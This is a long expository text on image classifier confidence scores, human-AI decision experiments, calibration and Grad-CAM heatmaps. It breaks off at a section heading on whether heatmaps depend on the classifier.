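Labels with nearly the same meaning also split the score. Suppose "laptop" scores 0.90 and the next label 0.05, and then the designers add "notebook computer", which gets the same logit as "laptop". Each then scores 0.47, so the gap drops from 0.85 to 0 and the ratio from 18 to 1. Adding any number of labels that score below the top two would leave the ratio unchanged.

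Wrong predictions with a large gap are the more dangerous errors. The classifier has no label for the teapot in the earlier example, yet "lorikeet" leads by 0.96 and scores 55 times as high as the second prediction. In the photograph of a real lorikeet, the same label leads by only 0.46. In the adversarial version of the bird photograph, the wrong label leads by 0.99 and scores 148 times as high as the second. An attack that stopped as soon as the label changed would leave a small gap, but an attacker can continue past that point.

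Using the logits instead of the softmax scores helps only if someone looks at more than the difference between the top two. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) plotted the largest and smallest logits for images of handwritten digits, adversarial images, random noise and pictures of unrelated objects. These two values separated the genuine digits from the rest fairly well, but the separation disappeared after softmax. Softmax discards the general level of the logits, and so does taking the difference between the top two. Handwritten digits are a very easy case, though, and the largest logit gave mixed results in the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues.

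### Catching mistakes with the gap

If a classifier's top score always equals its real chance of being right, the gap can't improve the decision to accept or reject a prediction. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) shows that ranking predictions by the top score is optimal for such a classifier, meaning no other ranking would let through fewer wrong predictions for the same number of right ones. Ranking by the difference between the top two logits is also optimal for this classifier if those two labels hold nearly all of the score, because the top score then depends almost entirely on that difference and the two rankings coincide.

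Real classifiers are not ideal, so ways of ranking their predictions have to be compared by experiment. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, compared several on 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images for any tuning and 45,000 for testing. They rescaled AURC, the average error rate among accepted predictions, so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The table gives their results for two networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL is the accurate classifier from the previous section whose scores were very poor at identifying its mistakes, and VGG16 is an older and less accurate one.

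| Predictions ranked by | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Gap | 0.382 | 0.190 |
| Ratio (difference of logits) | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Top score, temperature tuned for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap, temperature tuned for ranking | 0.196 | 0.189 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the gap was somewhat better than the top score, and the ratio was more than twice as good. On VGG16, both were slightly worse than the top score. Entropy was worse on both networks. Over all 84 classifiers, the average improvement was 0.055 for the ratio, 0.020 for the gap and zero for entropy. These averages favor the methods because they count a classifier as unchanged if a method did worse on it or improved by less than 0.01. Cattelan and Silva justify this by saying that an operator would keep the top score in such cases. For 26 of the 84 classifiers,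 no method they tried gave a worthwhile improvement on the top score.

They attribute the ratio's success to a particular kind of underconfidence. Some networks give too much of the total to labels that have almost no chance of being right, possibly because of training techniques that discourage scores near 1. This lowers the top score, but the ratio ignores all but the top two labels. For the photograph of the vase, halving the temperature raises the score for "vase" from 0.45 to 0.96 but the score for "husky" only to 0.51. Whether the increase for "vase" is justified depends on whether the many small scores reflect real doubt. They apparently did for VGG16 but not for EfficientNet-V2-XL.

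On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the top score does as well as the gap when the temperature is chosen to give the best ranking. The usual temperature, chosen for calibration, gave only 0.351 on that network. An operator who has labelled images can therefore fix the top score by tuning the temperature. Without labelled images, the operator can't know whether the network resembles EfficientNet-V2-XL or VGG16.

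The ratio has one practical advantage over the top score because changing the temperature doesn't change how it ranks images. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) prefers differences between raw logits for this reason. Doubling every logit doubles every difference, so the order of the images stays the same.

### The debate on iNaturalist

None of these measurements involved a person looking at a ranked list. On iNaturalist, a website and app where people upload photographs of wild plants and animals and help one another identify them, an image classifier shows users a ranked list of possible species for each photograph. Users have argued for years about whether they should also see the scores.

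In the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a staff member said the site hid the scores because they were mainly for ranking the suggestions, and people would be tempted to read them as confidence and trust the classifier over their own judgement. Several users agreed in another thread, *Computer Vision should tell us how sure it is of its suggestions*. One worried about students and other newcomers, and about high scores on lists that didn't contain the right answer.

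Other users wanted the scores because the order alone doesn't show how close the suggestions are. One proposed setting the top suggestion to 1 and expressing the others as fractions of it, which would show the ratios. Another compared the classifier to one that recognises three brothers, two of whom are identical twins. It might give 0.95 to one twin, 0.93 to the other and 0.65 to the third brother. These scores would show that either twin is a much better match than the third brother, though they couldn't be read as probabilities because they add up to far more than 1.

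The same user posted the scores for three photographs of ants, to show that the best of several bad suggestions differs from the best of several good ones. In two of the examples, the leading suggestion was wrong despite scoring 9 and 6 times as high as the runner-up. In the first, the shimmering golden sugar ant scored 64.3 out of 100 and the eastern black carpenter ant 7.0, but the community had identified the ant as the carpenter ant. In the second, the ant genus *Forelius* scored 50.0 and the next suggestion 8.3, but the community had settled on the red imported fire ant, which wasn't among the eight suggestions. The broader suggestions were right in both cases, with 77.9 for the genus of carpenter ants and 100 for the ant family. The user picked the three photographs to make a point, so they can't show how often a suggestion with a large lead is wrong.

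iNaturalist's newer iPhone app does display percentages. In the thread *Iphone app AI percentages*, one user took 29.9% for the wildflower *Trillium erectum* to be its chance of being correct, and was puzzled that the genus *Trillium* had 84.2%. Others explained that the species scores are relative and sum to 100%, and that the figure for a genus is the total for its species. The classifier had little doubt that the plant was a trillium but divided the score among several similar species, much as in the husky example.

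Some users find the numbers valuable. Bora, in *Feature parity request*, asked for them on Android because they make it easier to compare similar plants and decide which suggestion to check first. Another user in that thread asked whether nine out of ten suggestions scored at 90% would be correct, which is a question about calibration. The website still showed no scores when users discussed this in *CV confidence on website?*, though a browser extension could add them. The debate is good evidence of how people interpret ranked scores, but no one in it measured whether their identifications improve.

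### One label, ten labels or a conformal set

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that ran the census experiment, measured accuracy in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They recruited 600 people online and divided them equally among four displays: no predictions, the top-1 prediction with its score, the ten highest-scoring labels with their scores, and a conformal prediction set, which is a list whose length varies with the classifier's uncertainty.

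To build a conformal set, the designer chooses a target, such as 95%, and takes a large collection of labelled images that the classifier hasn't trained on. For each image, the program adds up the scores from the top of the list down to the correct label. It then sets a cut-off so that 95% of these totals are at or below it. For a new image, it lists labels from the top until their scores reach the cut-off. If the new images are of the same kind as the labelled ones, about 95% of the lists will contain the correct label, even if the scores are badly calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.95, the bird's set would be lorikeet and bee eater. The husky photograph would need 8 labels and the vase photograph 46, so the length of a set behaves more like the entropy than like the gap. The version in the experiment also penalised unlikely labels to keep the sets short, and it listed the labels in order of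 confidence but without their scores.

Each participant labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet. For each photograph, they chose one of the 1,000 categories, using the predictions, a search box or a tree of categories. They could see an example photograph for any label, and they earned $4 plus $0.25 for each correct answer. Four of the photographs were unaltered, and the other twelve had severe artificial blur, snow or frost. Half of the photographs were "hard", meaning roughly that the classifier had given the correct label a score below 0.49. Zhang and colleagues also balanced the photographs by whether their conformal sets were relatively small or large.

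Overall, people chose the correct label 41% of the time without predictions, 63% with the top-1 display, 64% with the top-10 list and 66% with conformal sets. The nine extra labels and scores in the top-10 list added about one percentage point over the top-1 display. The differences between displays were larger for some types of photograph. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers, followed in brackets by the percentage of photographs for which the display included the correct label.

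| Photographs | Top-1 with score | Top-10 with scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, smaller sets | 55.6 (40) | 64.5 (100) | 74.2 (90) |
| Corrupted, easy | 89.6 (100) | 85.7 (100) | 79.5 (100) |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 16.9 (0) | 36.3 (60) | 45.1 (90) |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 40.9 (10) | 30.1 (20) | 51.1 (90) |

A longer list helped when it included a correct label that the top-1 display lacked. When the classifier's first choice was already right, as with the easy corrupted photographs, the extra labels gave people more chances to choose a wrong one. For the corrupted photographs with the largest conformal sets, the top-10 list usually lacked the correct label and lowered people's accuracy to 30.1%, from 52.2% with no predictions. The conformal sets for these photographs averaged 91 labels, and people who saw them were about as accurate as people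 who saw no predictions.

Having the right label on the list was often not enough. When people with the top-10 list mislabelled an unaltered photograph, the correct label was on the list 80% of the time. When people with conformal sets did so, it was in the set 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that long lists are tiring to work through. They also suggest that the scores may have helped people with the top-10 list do better than those with conformal sets on the easy corrupted photographs, where some sets had fewer than ten labels. The experiment could not test this because it had no top-10 list without scores.

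Of the 35 people in the top-10 group who wrote that they trusted the predictions, about half said they gave more weight to those with high scores, such as 50% or more. This rule depends on the size of a score, not on its lead over the next one. The experiment left out photographs with many surrounding objects, so it can't show how people respond to a small gap that comes from two objects in one picture.

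### Shading every label by confidence

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, showed confidence with colour instead of numbers. Their 135 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. For each of 192 photographs, a participant gave an answer, saw the classifier's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. One display shaded all 16 labels from white to dark green according to their confidence scores. The other highlighted only the top label, always in the same green. In the shaded display, a small gap between the top two scores appears as two similarly dark labels, and a large gap appears as one dark label among pale ones.

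Each participant worked with one of three classifiers. One was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. On average, people's final answers were better than their first ones with every classifier and both displays, but the effect of the shading depended on the classifier.

| Classifier | Effect of shading on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect of shading on the odds of changing the first answer |
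|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

The effects are changes in odds, so the differences in accuracy are smaller than they may look. If people were right 70% of the time without the shading, 23% lower odds would reduce their accuracy to about 64%, and 14% higher odds would raise it to about 73%.

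With the best classifier, people changed their answers less often and were right more often, so they seem to have become better at choosing when to follow the advice. With the worst one, the shading made them change more answers and get fewer right. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think poor calibration may explain the worse results, since the worst classifier also had the largest calibration error and its shades may have misled people. They could not test this because the three classifiers differed in both accuracy and calibration.

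Neither experiment isolates the effect of the gap on users. The top-10 list and the shaded display both added labels as well as information about their relative scores, so any benefit could have come from seeing a label the participant hadn't thought of. The shading also showed how strong the top prediction was, which the plain display did not. To isolate the gap, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same labels in the same order, with the same top score, and change only the scores below it. For example, some participants would see a husky at 0.45 and a malamute at 0.44, while others would see the husky at 0.45 and the malamute at 0.06.

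## How people use a displayed confidence value

Designers who put a confidence score beside a label hope that users will accept predictions with high scores and look harder at those with low ones. This improves users' decisions if four things are true:

1. Wrong predictions tend to have lower scores than right ones.
2. Users notice the score.
3. Users accept high-scored predictions and check low-scored ones.
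4. Users judge the low-scored cases better than the classifier does.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It gives 80 of them high confidence scores, and 76 of those are right. It gives the other 20 low scores, and 10 of those are right. A user who accepts all 100 predictions makes 86 correct decisions. A user who accepts the 80 high-scoring predictions and judges the other 20 with 70% accuracy makes 90. If the user's accuracy on those 20 is only 50%, the total is 86 again and the checking was wasted effort. At 40% accuracy, the total drops to 84.

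### Where the mistakes are

Wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence scores, as the threshold rule showed on ImageNet, and Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. In two of their three tasks, one using beer reviews and the other book reviews, people decided whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. They had advice from an AI that was right about 42 of the 50. In both tasks, 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence scores.

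The AI was right about the other 18 of those 25 reviews, so a low score was a reason to check its advice rather than reject it. Someone who ignored the AI on this half would have had to judge more than 72% of the reviews correctly to do better. Accepting all of its advice on the upper half would have let one mistake through.

### Noticing the score and acting on it

The census experiment by Zhang and colleagues tested whether people respond to the score. Its 72 participants guessed each person's income bracket from eight facts, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, choosing between their own answer and the model's. These 40 cases came in equal numbers from five levels of model confidence between 50% and 100%. Half of the participants saw the model's well-calibrated score, worded as "correct N times out of 10" for similar people.

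Participants who did not see the score switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence, so they apparently couldn't tell which predictions were safe. Those who saw it switched more often when the score was above 80%, and perhaps a little less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to hand a case over to the model without seeing its answer, so the score alone influenced them.

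When Bansal and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI's advice, only 22% of the 409 answers they analysed mentioned its confidence score. The share of people who used the score was probably higher, because the question was open-ended. About a quarter of those who mentioned it had a personal cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. For the beer reviews, these cut-offs averaged 83%, but half of the AI's predictions, including 7 of its 8 mistakes, scored below about 89%. Someone using a cut-off of 83% may therefore have accepted some of those mistakes.

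A low score can also make people reject good advice. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people judged loan applications or job candidates with an AI's help. When the AI was right, people's odds of deciding correctly were 2.83 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low. Among people who saw a general explanation of the model, the fitted odds correspond to about 49% correct decisions at low confidence and 73% at high confidence. An explanation of the individual prediction raised the odds by a smaller factor, 1.46. However, everyone saw the score, and the high-scored cases may have been easier for people to judge, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference the display caused.

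### Whether people can improve on low-scored predictions

In the census experiment, showing the confidence score did not measurably improve accuracy. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. People were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, although the difference was smaller at low levels. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so when they rejected a low-confidence prediction, their own answer was usually no better.

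Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%, but people who saw the AI's recommendation and score reached 89%. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people with this help were about 20% more accurate in relative terms than people without it. For the book reviews, the improvement was only about 2%.

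Average accuracy does not explain this difference. On the beer reviews and logic questions, the AI was often right where people struggled, and vice versa. This happened less often on the book reviews. A user can gain more from checking low-scoring predictions when the user and the classifier make different mistakes.

These gains can't be credited to the score alone, because Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the recommendation without the score. Some or all of the improvement may have come from seeing a second opinion.

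### Scores against explanations in tables and text

Both experiments also compared the score with explanations, but neither used images. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, nine people saw an explanation in the form of a bar chart of census attributes, nine saw the score, and nine saw neither. People who saw the chart switched about equally often at every level of confidence, much like those who saw neither. People who saw the score switched more often than both other groups, especially at high confidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, but with nine people in each, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

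Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people, about 100 per group. Everyone who received advice saw the model's confidence score, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, one version highlighted the words that counted most towards the predicted label, the closest text equivalent of a heatmap. Another highlighted words for both labels. A third highlighted words for only the predicted label when the score was high, and for both labels when it was low. The researchers also tried explanations that a person had written or selected.

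None of these explanations was significantly better than the score alone. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the score alone and 88% when highlights for the predicted label were added. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the prediction helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. People still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the expert version that adapted to the score called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those shown only the score.

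This experiment is good evidence that an explanation may add little to a confidence score, at least for text. It doesn't show how well people would do with an explanation alone, because no group saw an explanation without a score.

### The cost of checking

Even a user who understands the score perfectly may sensibly accept a prediction that they could have improved on, because checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a rational user who can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone. With calibrated scores, this user accepts when

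$$P_{AI} \geq P_H - \frac{c}{g+b}$$

Here $P_{AI}$ is the score, $P_H$ is the user's own chance of being right, $c$ is the loss from the effort of solving the problem, $g$ is the reward for a correct answer and $b$ is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and the effort counts as a loss of 2. The last term is then 2/20, or 0.10. A user who would be right 80% of the time should accept any prediction with a score of at least 0.70. Between 0.70 and 0.80, accepting leads to more mistakes than solving the problem alone, but it saves enough effort to be worthwhile.

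Holstein and colleagues tested whether payment could change this. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories, and showed everyone the AI's confidence as very low, low, high or very high. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a 6-pence bonus when the AI's confidence was low and they classified the photograph correctly without accepting its answer.

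The targeted bonus reduced the share of AI answers that people accepted from 51% to 20%, but raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Accuracy rose more, from 49.9% to 57.3%, on photographs that the researchers had selected because people usually did better than the AI on them. A third group, which could earn a 3-pence bonus on any photograph, accepted even fewer answers and was slightly less accurate than the first group. Some of them chose to "solve" a photograph and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus.

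The overall percentages should be read with some caution because Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose results varied less. In the third group, this produced an overall acceptance rate of 13%, lower than the rate for any of the three types of photograph in the experiment. Still, the results suggest that showing people low confidence doesn't by itself get them to put in effort where it would help most.

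### Adding the user's evidence to the classifier's

Choosing between the classifier's answer and one's own throws away information, since both contain evidence about the correct label. A rational user would combine them. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence would be if the label were right as it would be if the label were wrong. Likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add:

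$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \ell_A + \ell_H$$

$\ell_A$ and $\ell_H$ are the log-likelihood ratios of the classifier's and the user's evidence. If the label is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone looks at the picture, a calibrated score $p$ gives $\ell_A = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If some labels are more common than others, a calibrated score already accounts for this, so the user can still add $\ell_H$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

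Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of lorikeets and bee eaters, and the classifier labels a photograph "lorikeet" with a score of 0.80. The odds in favour of this label are 4 to 1, so $\ell_A$ is ln 4, or about 1.4. The user notices a long, thin beak, which is six times as likely on a bee eater as on a lorikeet, so $\ell_H$ is −ln 6, or about −1.8. The sum is about −0.4, which corresponds to a 40% chance that the bird is a lorikeet, so the user should reject the label. If the score were 0.90, $\ell_A$ would be about 2.2 and the sum about 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance, so the user should accept the label.

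This rule works only if the score is calibrated. If the classifier is overconfident, so that predictions scored 0.90 are right only 80% of the time, the user will calculate a 60% chance that the label is correct when the real chance is 40%, and will accept a label that is probably wrong.

Someone told to check the lowest-scored fifth of the photographs needs only a good ranking. Squaring every score would leave the same photographs in that fifth, but it would lower this bird's score from 0.90 to 0.81 and reverse the decision about it.

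Users also have to judge the strength of their own evidence. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.48 between participants' confidence and their accuracy. This suggests some ranking ability, but combining this evidence correctly with the classifier's requires something closer to calibration. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) say in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that people are typically not good at stating their confidence in a calibrated way.

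A computer can avoid the problem by using the user's record instead. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that needs only the user's chosen label:

$$P(y \mid h) = \frac{c_{y,h}\,p_y}{\sum_k c_{k,h}\,p_k}$$

Here $p_y$ is the classifier's score for label $y$, and $c_{y,h}$ is how often the user has given answer $h$ when the correct label was $y$. In the original bird example, the scores were 0.72 for lorikeet, 0.27 for bee eater and 0.01 for toucan. Suppose the user says "bee eater", an answer they give for 70% of bee eaters, 10% of lorikeets and 5% of toucans. Multiplying each score by the matching percentage gives 0.189 for bee eater, 0.072 for lorikeet and 0.0005 for toucan. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives bee eater a 72% chance and lorikeet 28%, so the user's answer changes the prediction from lorikeet to bee eater.

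### Counting the same evidence twice

Both calculations assume that the user's evidence and the classifier's are independent given the correct label. If the user and the classifier both favour "lorikeet" by 4 to 1 because of the same green feathers, multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%, although the feathers support only 4 to 1, or 80%. Treating shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

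Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out how a rational person should correct for it. They treat evidence as a collection of cues and define the overlap $\lambda$ as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person should multiply $\ell_H$ and $\ell_A$ by these weights before adding them:

$$w_H = \frac{\tau_H - \lambda\tau_A}{\tau_H - \lambda^2\tau_A}, \qquad w_A = \frac{(1-\lambda)\tau_H}{\tau_H - \lambda^2\tau_A}$$

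Here $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ measure how informative the person's and the AI's cues are. With no overlap, both weights are 1. If the two are equally informative and share half their cues, both weights are 2/3. Equal weights below 1 shrink the total without changing its sign, so someone who leaves them out will be overconfident but will still choose the same answer.

Double-counting shared evidence can change the decision when the user and the classifier have unequal amounts of evidence. Suppose a user has 20 equally informative cues and is right 76.0% of the time alone. The classifier has 10 cues, 9 of which the user also has, and is right 69% of the time. The correct weights for their log-likelihood ratios are 0.92 for the user and 0.17 for the classifier, which raise the user's accuracy to 76.1%. Adding the two ratios without these weights gives 75.3%, so the user would do better without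 the classifier. In this model, double-counting lowers accuracy by at most about 1.3 percentage points for a user who is right 76% of the time alone and gives the classifier's evidence its full weight.

People may give a displayed confidence value much less than full weight. Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a chatbot's response. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that a rational person would have given it. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect, in which people entirely ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. The estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for one chatbot and 0.13 for the other, so there was little evidence to count twice. The overlap may well be higher when a person and a classifier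 look at the same photograph, but these data can't show that.

The formula that combines the classifier's probabilities with the user's record relies on an independence assumption. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this assumption also fails as the classifier approaches the best possible predictions from the image, making the combined probabilities less well calibrated. Their tests with people's labels for distorted photographs agreed with this result. A better classifier can therefore make the combined probabilities less trustworthy, even if it makes the answers more accurate.

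### Scores that are too high or too low

The effects of miscalibrated scores on people are easiest to see when the AI's accuracy stays the same. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photograph showed. People answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

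| AI's average confidence | Rate of adopting its advice | Improvement in accuracy (percentage points) | People who recognised the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

Scores that were too low made people reject more good advice, and scores that were too high made them accept more bad advice. In both cases, the AI improved people's performance about two fifths less than it did when its scores matched its accuracy.

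In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three quarters recognised the miscalibration, but final accuracy did not significantly improve. People who learned that the AI was underconfident trusted its predictions less than the matching group in the first experiment did, although they had reason to trust them more than the scores suggested. They seem to have treated miscalibration as a general fault in the AI instead of mentally adjusting its scores upward.

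Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that exaggerating the score can help people who make too little use of good advice. They first recorded how people changed their answers after receiving advice, and found that people left their answer unchanged about half of the time. They then trained a model of this behaviour and used it to choose a new formula for the displayed confidence:

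$$\text{displayed confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha A + \beta)}}$$

Here $A$ is the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended answer, $\alpha$ controls how fast the displayed value rises, and $\beta$ sets its minimum. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, 0.60 becomes 0.80 and 0.90 becomes 0.96. The recommended answer and the order of the cases stay the same.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested their fitted version on four two-answer tasks. Two used images of paintings from different periods and of American cities, and the other two used sarcastic comments and census data. Each task had 50 participants, who saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for the paintings and 1.7 for the cities.

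The "AI" in this experiment was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 90% of the paintings, while people alone were right about 64%. When the AI is that much more accurate, almost anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, just as Clara improved by accepting everything. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cases where people are usually better than the AI. Li and colleagues' AI was right only 70% of the time, which may be why overconfidence did harm in their study.

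The display can also mislead the user, an ethical objection that Vodrahalli and colleagues accept. They say their method is not suitable for practical use and is meant to show why designers should study how people respond to advice. A user who sees 0.80 can't know that the original score was 0.60, so can't weigh the prediction properly against other evidence. The benefit may also depend on keeping the user ignorant. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, people who learned that the AI was overconfident trusted it less and rejected more of its good advice.

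Calibration doesn't guarantee better decisions. Nalisnick and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which both calibrated and uncalibrated scores helped people. A possible explanation, which they attribute to Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, is that the user may have information the classifier lacks. Suppose 80% of predictions scored 0.80 are right, but the rate is 95% when the user finds the label convincing and 65% when the user doubts it. The score is calibrated overall, but it is too low for the first group and too high for the second. To fix this, a designer would have to calibrate the scores separately for different levels of the user's own confidence.

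### What people take "92%" to mean

A user might read "92%" as the chance that the label is right, as a score out of 100, or as a comparison with the other labels. At least one iNaturalist user mistook a relative score for a probability. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, most people who used a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was appropriate. They may have assumed the percentage was accurate, but they also had little chance of discovering the miscalibration because they got no feedback on their answers.

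Researchers themselves use "confidence" for quite different numbers.

| Experiment | Form of the display | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, census data | "Correct N times out of 10" | Calibrated probability, rounded |
| Bansal and colleagues, logic questions | Percentage | Top two scores, rescaled to sum to 100% |
| Cau and Spano, loan applications | Confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 | Entropy of the model's output |
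| Holstein and colleagues, distorted photographs | Four levels, from very low to very high | Calibrated score, sorted into groups |

The rescaling for the logic questions would turn scores of 0.45 and 0.15 into 75% and 25%, even though the other two answers had a combined score of 0.40. For the loan applications, Cau and Spano counted values below 44.3 as low confidence and values above 61.6 as high. The model chose only between approving and refusing a loan, so its preferred answer always had a probability of at least 50%, and a confidence of 44 must have meant something other than that probability.

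None of these four experiments changed only the number's description, for example from "confidence: 92%" to "relative score: 92%". The description would probably matter little to someone who accepts every prediction above 85%. For someone weighing the score against a beak that looks wrong for the label, "relative score" would at least be a warning that 92% may not be the chance that the label is right.

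## What a heatmap shows and whether it can reveal a mistake

A confidence score is one number for the whole photograph, so a user who sees "lorikeet, 0.72" can't tell which parts of the picture it came from. A heatmap shows those parts. Whether it also helps the user catch a wrong label depends on how the program computes and colours the map, and on how the user interprets it.

### How Grad-CAM works

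Each convolutional layer of a network outputs a stack of small grids, called channels. A high value in a grid means that a certain visual pattern is present at that place in the photograph. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last of these layers, because its channels respond to fairly complex things, such as parts of objects, and still record where they are. The method has five steps:

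1. Choose a label and compute the gradient of its logit with respect to every value in every channel. The gradient is the rate at which the logit would rise if that value rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each channel, which gives the channel a single weight for this label.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
4. Replace negative totals with zero.
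5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and colour it.

In symbols, the weight of channel $k$ for label $c$ and the resulting map are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

where $z_c$ is the label's logit, $A^k$ is the grid of values in channel $k$, and $N$ is the number of cells in the grid.

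Suppose the last layer has only two channels, each a 2×2 grid. One responds to green plumage and the other to thin, pointed shapes such as a beak. For the photograph of the bird, their values are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients of lorikeet's logit are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in the plumage channel, with an average of 0.5. In the beak channel they are −0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0, with an average of −0.2. The weighted sum is

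$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.2\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the finished map, the top left of the photograph is red, the bottom left is paler and the right half is blue. The top right cell is zero because the plumage there added 1 and the beak subtracted 1. As a result, the beak looks the same as empty background, even though it is the best reason to doubt "lorikeet".

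Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the chosen object. Real maps are finer than 2×2 but still coarse. For VGG-16, the grid is 14×14, so each cell covers a block of 16×16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Selvaraju and colleagues also sharpen the enlarged map by multiplying it by a map from guided backpropagation, which carries the gradient back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way. They call the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

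### Perturbation and relevance propagation

Perturbation methods change the photograph and measure the effect on the score. In the simplest version, occlusion, a program covers one patch of the photograph, runs the classifier again and records how far the label's score falls, then repeats this for every other patch. If hiding the bird's head cuts "lorikeet" from 0.72 to 0.30 and hiding a leaf leaves it at 0.71, the head is red on the map and the leaf is blue. The program needs no access to the network's internals, but it has to run the network once for every patch, whereas Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Covering a patch also makes the photograph unlike the training images, so some of the fall may be due to the cover itself rather than to what it hides.

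Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the label's logit among the pixels. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a share of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. Researchers often use different rules for different layers. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues use the proportional rule in the layers near the output and, in the convolutional layers, a rule that favours positive contributions.

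### The case for showing a heatmap with a single prediction

A designer who adds a heatmap to help people accept or reject a label is relying on four claims:

1. The map shows what the classifier used.
2. Wrong predictions rest on visibly wrong regions.
3. Users can see this.
4. They then reject the prediction.

All four could well be true in some cases. If a classifier labels a sparrow "lorikeet" because of the tropical flowers behind it, a heatmap that colors the flowers red and the bird blue would reveal the mistake. But the argument holds only if this happens often and heatmaps for correct predictions look different.

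### Whether the map depends on the classifier

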